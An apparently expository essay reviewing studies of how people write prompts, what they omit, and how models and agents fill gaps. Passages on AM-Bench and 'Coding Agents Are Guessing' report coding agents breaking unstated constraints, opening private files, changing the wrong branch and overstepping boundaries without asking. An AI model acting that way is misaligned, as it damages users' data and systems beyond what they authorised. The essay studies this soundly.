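Kim and colleagues trained models on simulated users who can state only the requirements they already know they have, and who discover a new one when the model asks about it directly or produces a draft that satisfies it. Because the researchers built in this behavior, the simulations can't show that real people behave this way. Their study with 75 real participants is more informative. Each participant wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three models over at least eight turns. The researchers found that participants genuinely reversed a preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations, and added to their goals far more often than they took anything back. Users were only slightly more satisfied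 with the trained model. Of its users, 84% rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, against 80% for the untrained model, which would be a difference of one person if the groups were equal in size.

Even experts need to revise. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues report on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves programs by generating variants and scoring them. Users supply a problem description, a starting program and a scoring function. The mathematicians typically began with a clear mathematical objective but still ran the same problem repeatedly with different settings. Most wrote a brief first description and expected to correct the system's response.

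Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking", but the goal often seems to have stayed the same. In one exchange, a mathematician was looking for a construction that used fewer hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions), and the search was failing because near misses earned no credit. The mathematician agreed to change the scoring to reward them, but warned that a 99% solution was very different from a complete one. Other revisions closed loopholes, such as one that let a program raise its score by redefining the length of a list. The paper separates learning about the problem from learning how the tool behaves, and much of the revision looks like learning about the tool.

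### Preferences that don't reach the prompt

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found good evidence that people can have a preference and fail to express it. Their 267 subjects chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote a prompt describing how they liked to choose, and then chose between 13 new pairs. The researchers varied the information they gave Claude Opus 4.5 about each subject and had it predict the new choices.

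| What the model received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Claude's prompts did almost as well as the choices, so a written prompt could contain most of the useful information. The subjects left some of it out of their own prompts, even though they could look at their earlier choices while writing. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's. But the gap in accuracy is only a few percentage points, and when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote did no better than the subjects' own. Even with all 13 choices, the model got about a quarter of its predictions wrong, so people may be making up some preferences on the spot.

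People can also describe their preferences wrongly. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI help with email to what they chose. The two were weakly correlated among people comfortable with AI (0.113) and negatively correlated among people who weren't (−0.550). Asking someone in the second group to write more would add wrong details as well as missing ones.

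### Whether to write everything down first

If people already have their goals and only struggle to express them, careful writing before the first output should help. Good questions should draw out nearly everything, and a requirement that turns up later is an avoidable omission. But if goals form partly during the exchange, even a careful description written in advance will contain guesses and gaps, and a quick draft, or two contrasting ones, would help more than another hour of planning. The two cases aren't fully separate, since some practitioners say drafting a specification made their intent clearer before a model had built anything.

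The evidence suggests that both happen, often to the same person in the same task. A sweater buyer can state a budget but may need to see some necklines before choosing one. Writing down what one already knows seems safe, because the writers in Kim and colleagues' study so rarely reversed a preference. The practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study did revise their rules, but those rules had to work for 100 tweets, while each writer had only one piece to finish.

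A better test would give people with the same starting goal different first drafts and check whether they end up wanting different things. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned people to different models, but they compared satisfaction and time spent rather than what people finally asked for. This matters because a model that helps people form their goals can also steer them, and people who fixate on a first draft may not notice the influence.

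In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) converted existing test tasks into conversations in which the user gradually reveals, revises or redirects the request. Models from several families did substantially worse in these conversations than when they received the full request at once. Someone who has used a chat to work out what they want may therefore get better results by putting their decisions into a fresh prompt than by continuing the conversation.

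## Deciding what information to include

People who know what they want still have to decide how much of it to write down and how to word it. If the output is wrong, the model may have misread the wording, or the prompt may have left something out. The difference matters because a suggested rewording can fix a bad term but can't supply a fact the person never mentioned.

### Why people suspect their words

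The vocabulary problem is researchers' name for the difficulty of finding the terms a system expects. It is older than language models. People searching the web for help with software also get stuck when they don't know what a feature is called. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, observed the problem in 11 of 16 people who used two GPT-4 assistants to get help with PowerPoint and Excel. Participants asked to reproduce an animated project timeline could see what should happen on the slide but didn't know what to call it, and many went through long rounds of trial and error. One tried "words like flip and move" and could not tell whether the prompt, the software or the answer was at fault.

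Nobody in the study finished a task completely. Khurana and colleagues did not test whether knowing the right terms would have helped anyone finish, and some of their results suggest that it would not have. One of the assistants could draw on the software's documentation, and experts rated its PowerPoint instructions 64% accurate, against 38% for the other assistant. Participants still didn't get significantly further with it, partly because they couldn't find the menus that the instructions mentioned. Better wording in a prompt can only improve the answer, and these participants often couldn't use a better answer. Most of them also reported little difficulty working out what to type.

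Another participant asked for a shape to move "almost like a zigzag". The everyday word seems to have conveyed the idea well enough, but the assistant without the documentation gave directions to a zigzag menu option that the software didn't have.

Beginning programmers have made similar complaints about being misunderstood. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment with 120 students. Each student saw the first line of a function (a small, named piece of a program), which gave its name and inputs, and a few examples of inputs with the correct outputs. The student then described the function in English. The model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, received the description and the first line but not the examples, which were used to test its code. Students eventually solved 57% of their problems, although only 24% of their attempts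 succeeded.

In interviews afterwards, students made 91 comments about the model failing to understand, 23 of them from students who thought their description had been good. Forty-six students thought the model worked by spotting keywords, and some of them imagined it looking the words up in a sort of dictionary. Anyone who believes this will naturally respond to a failure by trying more technical words, and 21 students reported adding coding language to prompts that hadn't worked.

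However, only four students specifically mentioned forgotten terminology as a problem, while 48 said they had added detail. One student's account shows how easy it is to confuse missing terminology with missing detail. The student had forgotten to say that the function should return something, and after adding this, saw a return statement in the code. The student concluded that the model was looking for words that matched built-in functions. But the edit had also supplied a missing requirement, which explains the improvement just as well.

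The students' suspicion had some statistical support. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) published 1,749 prompts that 80 students had written in this experiment, and found that prompts with certain technical terms succeeded more often. The terms themselves may help, but students who know them may also be better at choosing what to mention. Separating these explanations requires changing only the terms in a prompt.

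### Changing only the terms

Lucchetti and colleagues did this in *Substance Beats Style*. They took each student's first and last prompt for each problem, 953 prompts in all, and marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as strings (pieces of text), lists and loops. They then replaced the references to one concept at a time with another expression that students use. For example, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers". They tried 65 such replacements. Two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, generated 200 programs from each prompt before and after the change, so that a lucky or unlucky output would make little difference.

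Some replacements made a prompt more precise and others made it less precise. If vocabulary had been holding the students back, the precise terms should have made some of the failing prompts succeed, but they mostly didn't. Only two replacements, "argument" for a function's input and "change" for converting a value to another type, reliably raised success, and both did so only with the larger model. "Argument" is a standard term, so the paper's conclusion that correct terms brought no reliable gains is slightly too strong. But with 65 replacements and two models, two small gains could easily be chance.

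Vocabulary does matter when the wrong word changes the request. Success fell when "print" or "display" replaced "return", and when "set" replaced "list". These words mean different things to a programmer. A function that prints a total puts it on the screen, while one that returns a total passes it to the rest of the program. A set is a different kind of collection from a list. Someone who writes "print" when they mean "return" has remembered the requirement but stated it wrongly, which is a commission error.

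Replacing the students' own wording with the more technical phrase "execute a for loop with" lowered success with both models, possibly because the automatic replacement made some sentences awkward.

### Finding the missing fact

Lucchetti and colleagues then examined what information the prompts contained. They followed 303 sequences of prompts across 33 problems, each sequence written by one student working on one problem. Four people who had taught programming listed the "clues" for each problem, the pieces of information that successful prompts tended to contain. Most problems had between three and eight clues. The annotators recorded which clues were in a student's first prompt, and whether each revision added a clue, removed one or only reworded the prompt.

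A problem called total_bill shows how this works. The function takes a shopping list and a sales tax rate, and works out the bill. In one example, the list contains six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50 each, with a tax rate of 0.07. The calculation is:

6 × 0.99 + 1 × 1.49 + 2 × 3.50 = 14.43

14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401

The expected answer is 15.44. One student's first prompt described the two inputs and told the model to multiply the second and third items in each inner list, add up the results, and multiply the sum by the sales tax plus one. This was correct, but the code failed some tests because the student hadn't mentioned rounding. The student then kept the same text and added a sentence telling the model to "shorten it to two decimal places" if the number was longer, and the new code passed every test.

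"Shorten" is not the technical term, and it could even mean cutting off the extra digits, which would turn 2.999 into 2.99 instead of 3.00. It was good enough here because it added a missing requirement. The student also never wrote that the function should return the total, which the annotators listed as one of the problem's eight clues, but the code returned it anyway. The first prompt therefore had at least two gaps, and only one caused a problem.

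Across all the problems, 86% of sequences succeeded when the final prompt contained every clue, compared with 40% when at least one was missing. The 40% overstates how well students could do without the information. Lucchetti and colleagues found that in most of the successful prompts with missing clues, the student had typed in the answers to the examples, the function's name or inputs revealed the clue, or the student had described the wrong kind of data but Python happened to handle both kinds the same way.

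Some prompts contained every clue and still failed. In one problem, students had to describe a function that adds up the masses of the planets in a table. One student wrote "If the key is a planet", where a key is the name that labels an entry. The table was called "planets", so the model produced code that checked whether each name was in the table, which was always true. The wording caused this failure, but it isn't clear that a better technical vocabulary would have prevented it. Another student's failing and successful prompts differed only by a comma. Two outputs aren't enough to tell whether the comma helped or the student was lucky the second time.

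The evidence about clues is weaker than the evidence about terms. Lucchetti and colleagues changed the terms in prompts, but they only observed which clues students included. They didn't add the missing clues to failed prompts and run them again. The annotators also chose the clues partly by reading successful prompts, which builds in some of the connection between clues and success. And students who include every clue may write better prompts in other ways, an objection that also applies to the correlation with technical terms. The total_bill example is more convincing than the averages because most students who attempted it succeeded on their second try after adding the same missing fact.

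Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, provide some of the missing experimental evidence. They used GPT-4.1 to write a very detailed description of each of 284 programming problems, then made shorter versions. On a set of general Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a mid-sized open model, succeeded 28% of the time with no description, 80% with a 50-word summary, and 86% with either a 100-word summary or the full description. On harder problems, where a program has to divide its work between processors, success rose from 48% with no description to 80% with a 200-word summary and 97% with the full description.

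A summary changes the wording as well as the amount of information, but Zi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they only deleted whole sentences or paragraphs, so wording can't explain the difference. The most useful details were exact descriptions of the input and output, instructions for unusual cases, and the steps to follow. The researchers rewrote the full descriptions until this model did well on them, so the 97% isn't impressive in itself. Deleting sentences at random also doesn't imitate what people leave out. A beginner is unlikely to forget a function's main purpose, but could easily forget to say what it should do with an empty list.

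### Rewording in circles

Students who had left out a clue often didn't look for it. Lucchetti and colleagues grouped each student's prompts by the test results they led to, and found that some students kept returning to the same wrong results. Sequences of prompts with such a cycle ended in success 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those without one. Sequences with longer cycles ended in success 14% of the time.

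One student working on total_bill started with a prompt that included most of the clues but not the one about rounding. The second prompt made a trivial change. The third added more detail about the layout of the shopping list, which the student had already described well, and led back to an earlier set of wrong results. The fourth added a different missing clue, about multiplying each item by its quantity. The student then gave up. Other students who reached the same point solved the problem by mentioning rounding.

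Of the edits that students made within cycles, 90% were to prompts with missing clues, and 75% only rewrote clues that were already there. Some rewrites made a clue more or less detailed, but 54% left the level of detail unchanged. Roughly 40% of all the edits within cycles therefore changed only the phrasing.

Adding detail to an existing clue could be worthwhile. Of the 44 sequences that escaped a cycle, 20 did so this way, 13 by adding a new clue and only 7 through a trivial edit. But when a prompt contained fewer than half of the clues, adding or removing detail led to success only 11% of the time. Sequences without cycles succeeded 72% of the time, but hard problems probably cause both cycles and failures, so a student who stopped rewording wouldn't necessarily do as well.

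Rewording makes more sense from the student's side, because it often works when a person misunderstands a request. The listener usually knows enough about the situation to fill in the rest. The model's behaviour can also encourage the habit. Nguyen and colleagues counted 104 submissions in which a student changed the prompt and got the same code back, which happened to 72 of the 120 students. A student who sees this can easily conclude that the model misunderstood a sentence, and reword it again.

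The code is a better hint, but only to someone who can read it. A programmer reading the first total_bill function would notice that no line rounds the result. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners showed that they understood code written by a model in only 52 of 160 tasks (32.5%). In another 55 tasks, they understood the problem description but not the code. They did worse when the code contained a mistake, which is when they would most need to understand it.

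### Guessing what the model will infer

The student who forgot to mention rounding had the answer 15.44 on the screen, but the model had never received it. People can easily lose track of the difference between what they can see and what the model has been given, particularly when the missing detail is as ordinary as rounding a shopping bill.

Prompt writers also have a good reason to leave things out, since spelling out every detail takes time and most details don't need it. Lucchetti and colleagues describe prompting as a trade-off between the effort of describing a task and the chance of getting the right result. The writer has to guess which details the model will supply. Almost any function that calculates a total will return it, so the student could leave that out. People expect a bill to be rounded, but plenty of code multiplies prices without rounding, so the student should mention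 it. A student who has completed one programming course has seen too little code to tell which details are safe to omit, even if they understand the problem perfectly. Experienced programmers have seen more code, but they also have to guess, and the right guess changes as models get better at inferring what people mean.

True but unnecessary details in a prompt can mislead the model. In the planets problem, one student mentioned that the names in the table began with a capital letter, and the model's code then treated every capitalized name as a planet. When the student deleted this detail, the model wrote code that checked for the eight planets by name, and it passed. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports something similar in tests of ten models, identifying 69 programming tasks in which altering the original description consistently improved the results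 of several models. These findings support removing distractions from a prompt, but not leaving out requirements such as the tax rate for a function that calculates tax.

### Newer models and other students

The students in *Substance Beats Style* had each taken a single programming course, at one of three selective American institutions. They wrote their prompts in 2023 for a model that OpenAI first released in 2021. Lucchetti and colleagues found that the prompts were still difficult for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, but students might have written different prompts for a newer model. The clues also reflect what experts thought was important, although the researchers examined the exceptions and found no case in which a student seemed to be working from a different set.

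A larger study with a somewhat newer model also found many omissions. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming Tasks*, Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) studied more than 900 students in an introductory course at the University of Auckland in 2024. The students saw pictures of six programming problems and described the problems to GPT-4o mini, which couldn't see the pictures. The researchers examined 1,286 first prompts that had failed. In the three easier problems, between 64% and 89% of these prompts lacked a proper description of what the function should return, and between 87% and 94% didn't specify the type of value, such as a whole number.

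Pădurean and colleagues think students either didn't realise these details were important or relied too much on the model to infer them. Some students commented that the model had filled in gaps for them. But the researchers examined only failed prompts, so it isn't clear whether successful prompts had fewer omissions. They also counted some omissions that couldn't have caused a failure by themselves, such as missing input names, which the tests didn't check.

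The number of mistakes in a student's first prompt was at most weakly correlated with how many more messages the student needed (correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.19). This may be because a count gives every mistake the same weight, whether it leaves out one detail or makes the whole purpose of the function unclear. One student described a function for adding up even numbers, and the model wrote code that did this correctly. The code failed only because the function had to be called "foo" and the student hadn't mentioned the name. No model could have guessed the name, but a single follow-up message fixed the problem.

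Students did far better in *Commenting with Copilot* (Giacaman, Terragni and colleagues, 2026). Between 2023 and 2026, 1,161 second-year students wrote comments to get GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to reproduce three short Java programs. Their code eventually passed all the tests in 99.3% of cases. These students were more experienced than those in the earlier experiment, and they had a week and as many attempts as they liked. They could also see a picture of the finished code, which gave them the facts and the correct terms. The result shows that students can describe a program successfully when they have the information in front of them, but not which part of that information they needed.

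In their written reflections, students stressed information more often than vocabulary. Giacaman and colleagues found that 196 of 1,158 students emphasised stating specifics explicitly, while 19 mentioned using the right terms. Another 85 said that finding the right wording was tedious. However, a language model sorted the reflections into these categories, and a student who praised "specific" prompts could have meant exact words as well as extra facts.

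Both studies support the conclusion of *Substance Beats Style*, but neither repeated its tests by swapping terms in the students' prompts or comparing the clues in successful and unsuccessful ones. Both also concern programming, where a clumsy description such as "shorten it to two decimal places" can still identify the right calculation. Vocabulary may matter more in other fields. Lucchetti and colleagues cite earlier work showing that image generators are very sensitive to the choice of keywords. Instead of learning the proper names, the PowerPoint users might have been able to describe where each shape should start, where it should move and when it should stop. A participant who types only "flip" leaves out those details as well as the technical term.

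## What models do with what a prompt leaves out

The student working on total_bill left two gaps in the first prompt, and the model filled only one. Anyone who could predict which gaps a model will fill could safely write short prompts. Researchers have looked for patterns in what chat models and agents fill in.

### A trip advisor with twenty requirements

One published prompt for a trip advisor tells the model to recommend destinations, places to stay and restaurants, consider the user's budget and dates, sound friendly, ask about unclear preferences and avoid handling bookings. This fairly careful prompt doesn't mention visas or the weather, so someone who asks for a week in China in July could get a good itinerary but not find out about the entry rules until they reach the airport.

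Yang and colleagues used this advisor as one of their three tasks, alongside explaining code and describing products for a shop. They drew up 20 requirements for each task. Some came from published prompts, and GPT-4o suggested the rest by imagining failures or looking for faults in the outputs of smaller models. Three people then reviewed the list for each task, and one vote was enough to keep a requirement. This standard is lenient, so some gaps in the experiment wouldn't be omission errors for a real developer. For example, the trip advisor's list includes tips for people with different levels of experience, which many developers would be content to leave out.

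Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and the researchers rotated the selection so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They ran the prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Automatic checks recorded which requirements the outputs met, and a human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of the sampled results.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, outputs met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, so stating it would have made almost no difference. The table shows how often this happened for different kinds of requirement, some of which overlap.

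| Kind of requirement | Example | Met almost always when unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Start with a short summary | 70.7% |
| Taken from published prompts | Show enthusiasm for new cultures | 65.2% |
| Applies to every request | Be clear and engaging | 53.2% |
| Content | Suggest public transport | 39.9% |
| Style | Use vivid language | 32.0% |
| Applies only to some requests | Warn about weather that could affect an activity | 22.9% |

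Developers seem to specify what models least need to be told. Models mostly met the requirements in the published prompts even when those requirements were left out, and only 14.3% of the requirements were conditional, applying only to some requests. A developer writing a prompt for a trip advisor can easily think to ask for a friendly tone, which companies already train their models to produce, but will think of a visa rule only when picturing a traveller crossing a border.

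### Defaults that change

A model that fills a gap in a prompt correctly today may stop doing so after an update, even if the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates left the models' behaviour stable or improved it, but in 5.9% of cases, compliance with an unstated requirement fell by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that a shopper could skim.

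Changes to the rest of the prompt also affect whether a model meets an unstated requirement. Compliance with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as compliance with stated ones. If a developer adds a sentence about restaurants, the model can therefore stop including a weather warning that the prompt never asked for.

Before developers can state a missing requirement, they have to discover it, and Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many outputs that takes:

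N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − r × v × d)

Here p is the desired chance of discovering the requirement, r is the share of requests to which it applies, v is the share of those requests in which the output violates it, and d is the chance that the developer notices a violation. Suppose that a fifth of the requests involve a visa, the advisor forgets to mention it half the time, and the developer always notices. Then r × v × d is 0.1, and the developer has to read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of finding the problem. If the developer notices only half of the violations, they have to read 59. The higher number seems more realistic, because a person who forgot about visas when writing the prompt could easily forget about them when reading the outputs.

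### The cost of stating everything

Writing every requirement into the prompt makes models follow each one less reliably. In the same experiments, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Some of the loss comes from conflicting requirements. For example, asking for a code explanation that a near-beginner can follow made models less likely to describe how the code handles errors. About 11.4% of requirement pairs conflicted in this way. Models also followed some requirements less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o followed a requirement to use analogies and examples 81.3% less often in prompts with many requirements.

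Yang and colleagues call stating every requirement an "anti-pattern", which seems too strong. When they repeated the experiments with health advice and lesson plans, models met 78.5% of the requirements in prompts that stated 19, but only 59.5% of unstated requirements. Adding a requirement makes models less likely to meet the others, so the best candidates for removal are those that models meet anyway.

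The researchers also tested this kind of removal. They started from prompts with 19 requirements and had a program search for a better selection to include for Llama 3.3 70B, scoring each candidate on all the requirements, including those it left out. For product descriptions, average compliance rose from 83.5% to 92.2%. For the trip advisor, it rose only from 80.3% to 81.0%, but the prompt became 43% shorter, which means that much of the original text had little effect on compliance. The search works only if the developer has already done the hard part, which is to list all the requirements and find a way to check each.

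### Agents without a goal, context or constraints

An agent that misses a requirement may delete something, rather than just produce a worse text as a chat model would. Huang and colleagues tested agents built on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3 on AM-Bench, their benchmark of complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks. They scored whether the agent finished the original task and whether it followed the original constraints, including those it had never seen.

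| What the agent was told | Finished | Kept the constraints | Both | Tokens used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127 |
| No goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181 |
| Key context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126 |
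| No constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138 |

Agents without a clear goal mostly didn't finish. In the line-counting task, for example, the prompt without a goal gave only the file's location and some restrictions, so nobody could have worked out what the user wanted.

Agents used more tokens, and so cost more to run, when prompts left out context. In a task to write a sales report, the weaker versions of the prompt omitted which data source was authoritative. Huang and colleagues think the agents spent the extra tokens finding and comparing possible sources. They present cost as the main effect of unclear context, but the agents also finished far fewer tasks, which would bother most users more than the added cost.

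The results for constraints are the most worrying because the user would see nothing wrong. Agents that had been told no constraints finished as often as fully informed ones, but every run they finished broke at least one constraint. They asked for clarification in only 4.9% of runs when the constraints were missing, compared with 31.8% when the goal was missing. This makes sense, since an agent can carry on without constraints but gets stuck without a goal.

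But the zero in the table exaggerates the danger. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full version prohibited the agent from opening certain profiles and validation files, and the tool descriptions warned that these contained private information. The version without constraints omitted the warnings and included an instruction to use any such material that "appears useful". Real users who forget to mention a restriction seldom encourage the agent to break it, as this version did.

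### Naming the thing to change

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested coding agents on DevOps, the maintenance of running software, which includes jobs such as deleting old branches (parallel copies of the code) and undoing a faulty release. They built 69 such jobs around documented incidents, security flaws or the behaviour of real tools. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the object to act on, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. They ran the resulting 2,208 prompts on five combinations of a model and a coding agent, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4. The agents acted without human approval.

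Vagueness about the object had the largest effect. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success (doing the right thing and nothing more) fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique object to 8.6% with the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Agents changed a wrong object in 75.1% of those vaguest cases. Agents can often work out what to do with a branch once they know which one is meant, and making the action less clear had a milder effect, lowering safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%.

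The possible consequences of a mistake barely changed how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it could have spread through a shared system.

Ji and colleagues report that the agent overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, depending on the combination. Across all runs, the figure was 27% to 46%. Two of the three models were small, and the approval step was switched off, though many users would have kept it on.

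Agents here changed the wrong thing when a name was missing, whereas missing context in AM-Bench mostly left their work unfinished. This is probably because a software project contains many things the user could plausibly mean. An agent told to delete "the old branch" will find several branches and can pick one, so the job looks finished.

### Which facts help with bugs and features

One sentence that people leave out of a prompt may be more useful to a coding agent than much of what they include. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests from real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of them, users stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with an extra such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in two standard benchmarks were that sparse, because those benchmarks use detailed reports that developers wrote for one another.

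The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests. All seven models they tested solved fewer of the rewritten tasks, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features.

Kim and colleagues removed facts one at a time, using four of the models, to find out which mattered. For bug fixes, the desired behaviour (what the software should do instead) mattered most. Removing it lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, and every model got significantly worse. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's computer and any other extras lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total, and none of these removals caused a significant drop. An agent that can run the code can probably reproduce many bugs by itself. But someone who types "Server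 crashes on empty input, fix it" hasn't said whether the server should show an error message or return an empty result, and the code may not make that clear.

Requests for new features already describe the desired behaviour, and the most useful addition was the reason for wanting the feature. Including it added 3.4 points on average, but the effect was statistically significant for only one of the four models. Only 5% of real requests included the desired behaviour or the motivation.

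Casual wording made no significant difference in any of the eight comparisons, which fits the earlier finding that students' prompts failed more from missing facts than from missing terminology. These results are for a single message. The real users could reply when the agent chose the wrong behaviour, so their omissions probably led to an extra round more often than to a failed task.

### Well-sourced answers to a different question

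Omissions are harder to spot in a long report. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep-research agents, which search the web and write long answers with citations. They first collected 176 cases in which three junior researchers had to add information to a query after an unsatisfactory answer. The additions were mostly limits on the question (such as a time period or a group of patients), precise terms, and preferences about the answer. Wen and Dong's team then removed or blurred the same kinds of information in queries from three benchmarks and scored the agents' answers against the original queries.

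On the ResearchQA benchmark, GPT-5.4 with search tools scored 0.610 with the full query. Its score fell to 0.466 without the limits, 0.449 with vaguer terms and 0.215 when all three kinds of information were missing. Removing only the preferences had a smaller effect, which was often not significant across the three benchmarks. The citations remained about as accurate.

One complete query asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the operation from the query, another agent, DR Tulu-8B, wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its answer's score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader could have checked the sources, found them all sound, and still learned about the wrong patients. But the agent answered another query, about a skin disease, just as well without the words "moderate-to-severe", because its answer covered severe cases anyway.

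The result for precise terms need not contradict the experiments in which changing students' vocabulary made little difference, because the replacements in those experiments mostly kept the meaning. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, replaced the name of a particular species with "a fungus", which removes a fact as well as a technical term.

### When a vaguer prompt gives better code

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* provides some contrary evidence. The study tested ten models on two sets of programming problems, before and after removing one requirement from each description. Success fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, where descriptions average 231 characters, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench problems include a full description, input limits, a required format and worked examples, so a requirement deleted from one place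 often still appears in another.

The small change on LiveCodeBench is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The average model failed 38.7 problems that it had previously solved, and solved 29.4 that it had previously failed. One of the newly solved problems was to find the shortest route through every city in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities, which for the sample network was 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. One model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 2 × 9 − 4 = 14. After the researchers deleted a line giving the maximum length of a road, the model wrote a correct program.

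Their explanation is that the deleted line, together with a note about very large numbers, had led the model to retrieve a memorised solution to a different problem. Without that line, the model worked from the actual description. They found similar patterns when they replaced specific terms with vaguer ones, which sometimes seemed to stop a model from retrieving an unsuitable solution.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each model wrote only one program per prompt, and almost any edit can change a program. Vaguer wording helped at least two models on the 69 problems mentioned earlier, but about 58 such problems would be expected if each model's improvements had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems. For removed requirements, the study found 27 such problems, fewer than the 31 or so expected by chance. Some descriptions may well mislead models, but a writer can't use the study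 to tell beforehand which line to delete.

### What to state and what to leave out

A workable rule is to state a requirement if the model can't find it out, or if a wrong guess would be serious and hard to notice. For most tasks, this means stating what the finished result should be, which object or data to use, what the question covers, and any rule that applies only in certain cases. For an agent, it also means stating what the agent must not touch. Huang and colleagues suggest writing these limits first when time is short, although they haven't tested that advice. A person asking for a summary of a public article can leave these limits out.

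A one-off prompt can usually leave out ordinary layout, a pleasant tone and facts that an agent can look up in the files. A small detail belongs in the prompt when two reasonable outputs would differ on it. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a program that removes duplicates from a list. Someone who needs the remaining items in their original order has to say so, because a program that scrambles them has still removed the duplicates.

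By this rule, the trip advisor's developer should add the visa and weather requirements and could try deleting the instruction to be clear and engaging. The developer should keep the deleted instruction on a separate list, as Yang and colleagues recommend, to recheck whenever the model changes.

Stronger models fill in more of the common knowledge and conventions that a prompt leaves out. In the trip-advisor experiments, o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o also handled a long list of requirements better than Llama did. Models released since then probably need fewer instructions about conventions, though none of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

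Stronger models have had much less of an advantage when the missing facts are ones only the user knows. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna were the two best models in AM-Bench with complete information, but came fourth and fifth out of five on the incomplete versions. In *RealSWE*, the stronger models lost about the same fraction of their scores as the weaker ones. A better model may know that July is hot and wet in much of China and that some visitors need a visa, but it can't know which passport the traveller holds unless the prompt includes it or the model asks.

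## Judging a prompt by its outputs and revising it

People find out which gaps a model has filled by running the prompt and reading the output, often only once. The risk of overgeneralizing from a single run depends on how often the prompt works.

### How much one or two outputs show

A prompt that produces an acceptable output 60% of the time will probably succeed on its first run, and a person who stops testing there will rely on a prompt that fails two times in five. A prompt that works 40% of the time will fail twice in a row in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, and someone who sees two failures could easily give up. But the chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, so a person who needs only one good output could run the prompt again.

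The problems that practitioners described to van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026) included a model that worked "two times in five".

Rewording a prompt after each failure makes it harder to tell whether the edits helped. If every version works 40% of the time, the edits make no difference, but a person still has a 78% chance of seeing a success within three attempts and will probably credit the last edit.

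A run of successes is better evidence, but it has to be longer than most people would guess. If a prompt fails with probability f, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Clean runs in a row | Chance if the prompt works 60% of the time | Chance if it works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 36% | 81% |
| 5 | 8% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 12% |
| 29 | practically 0 | 4.7% |

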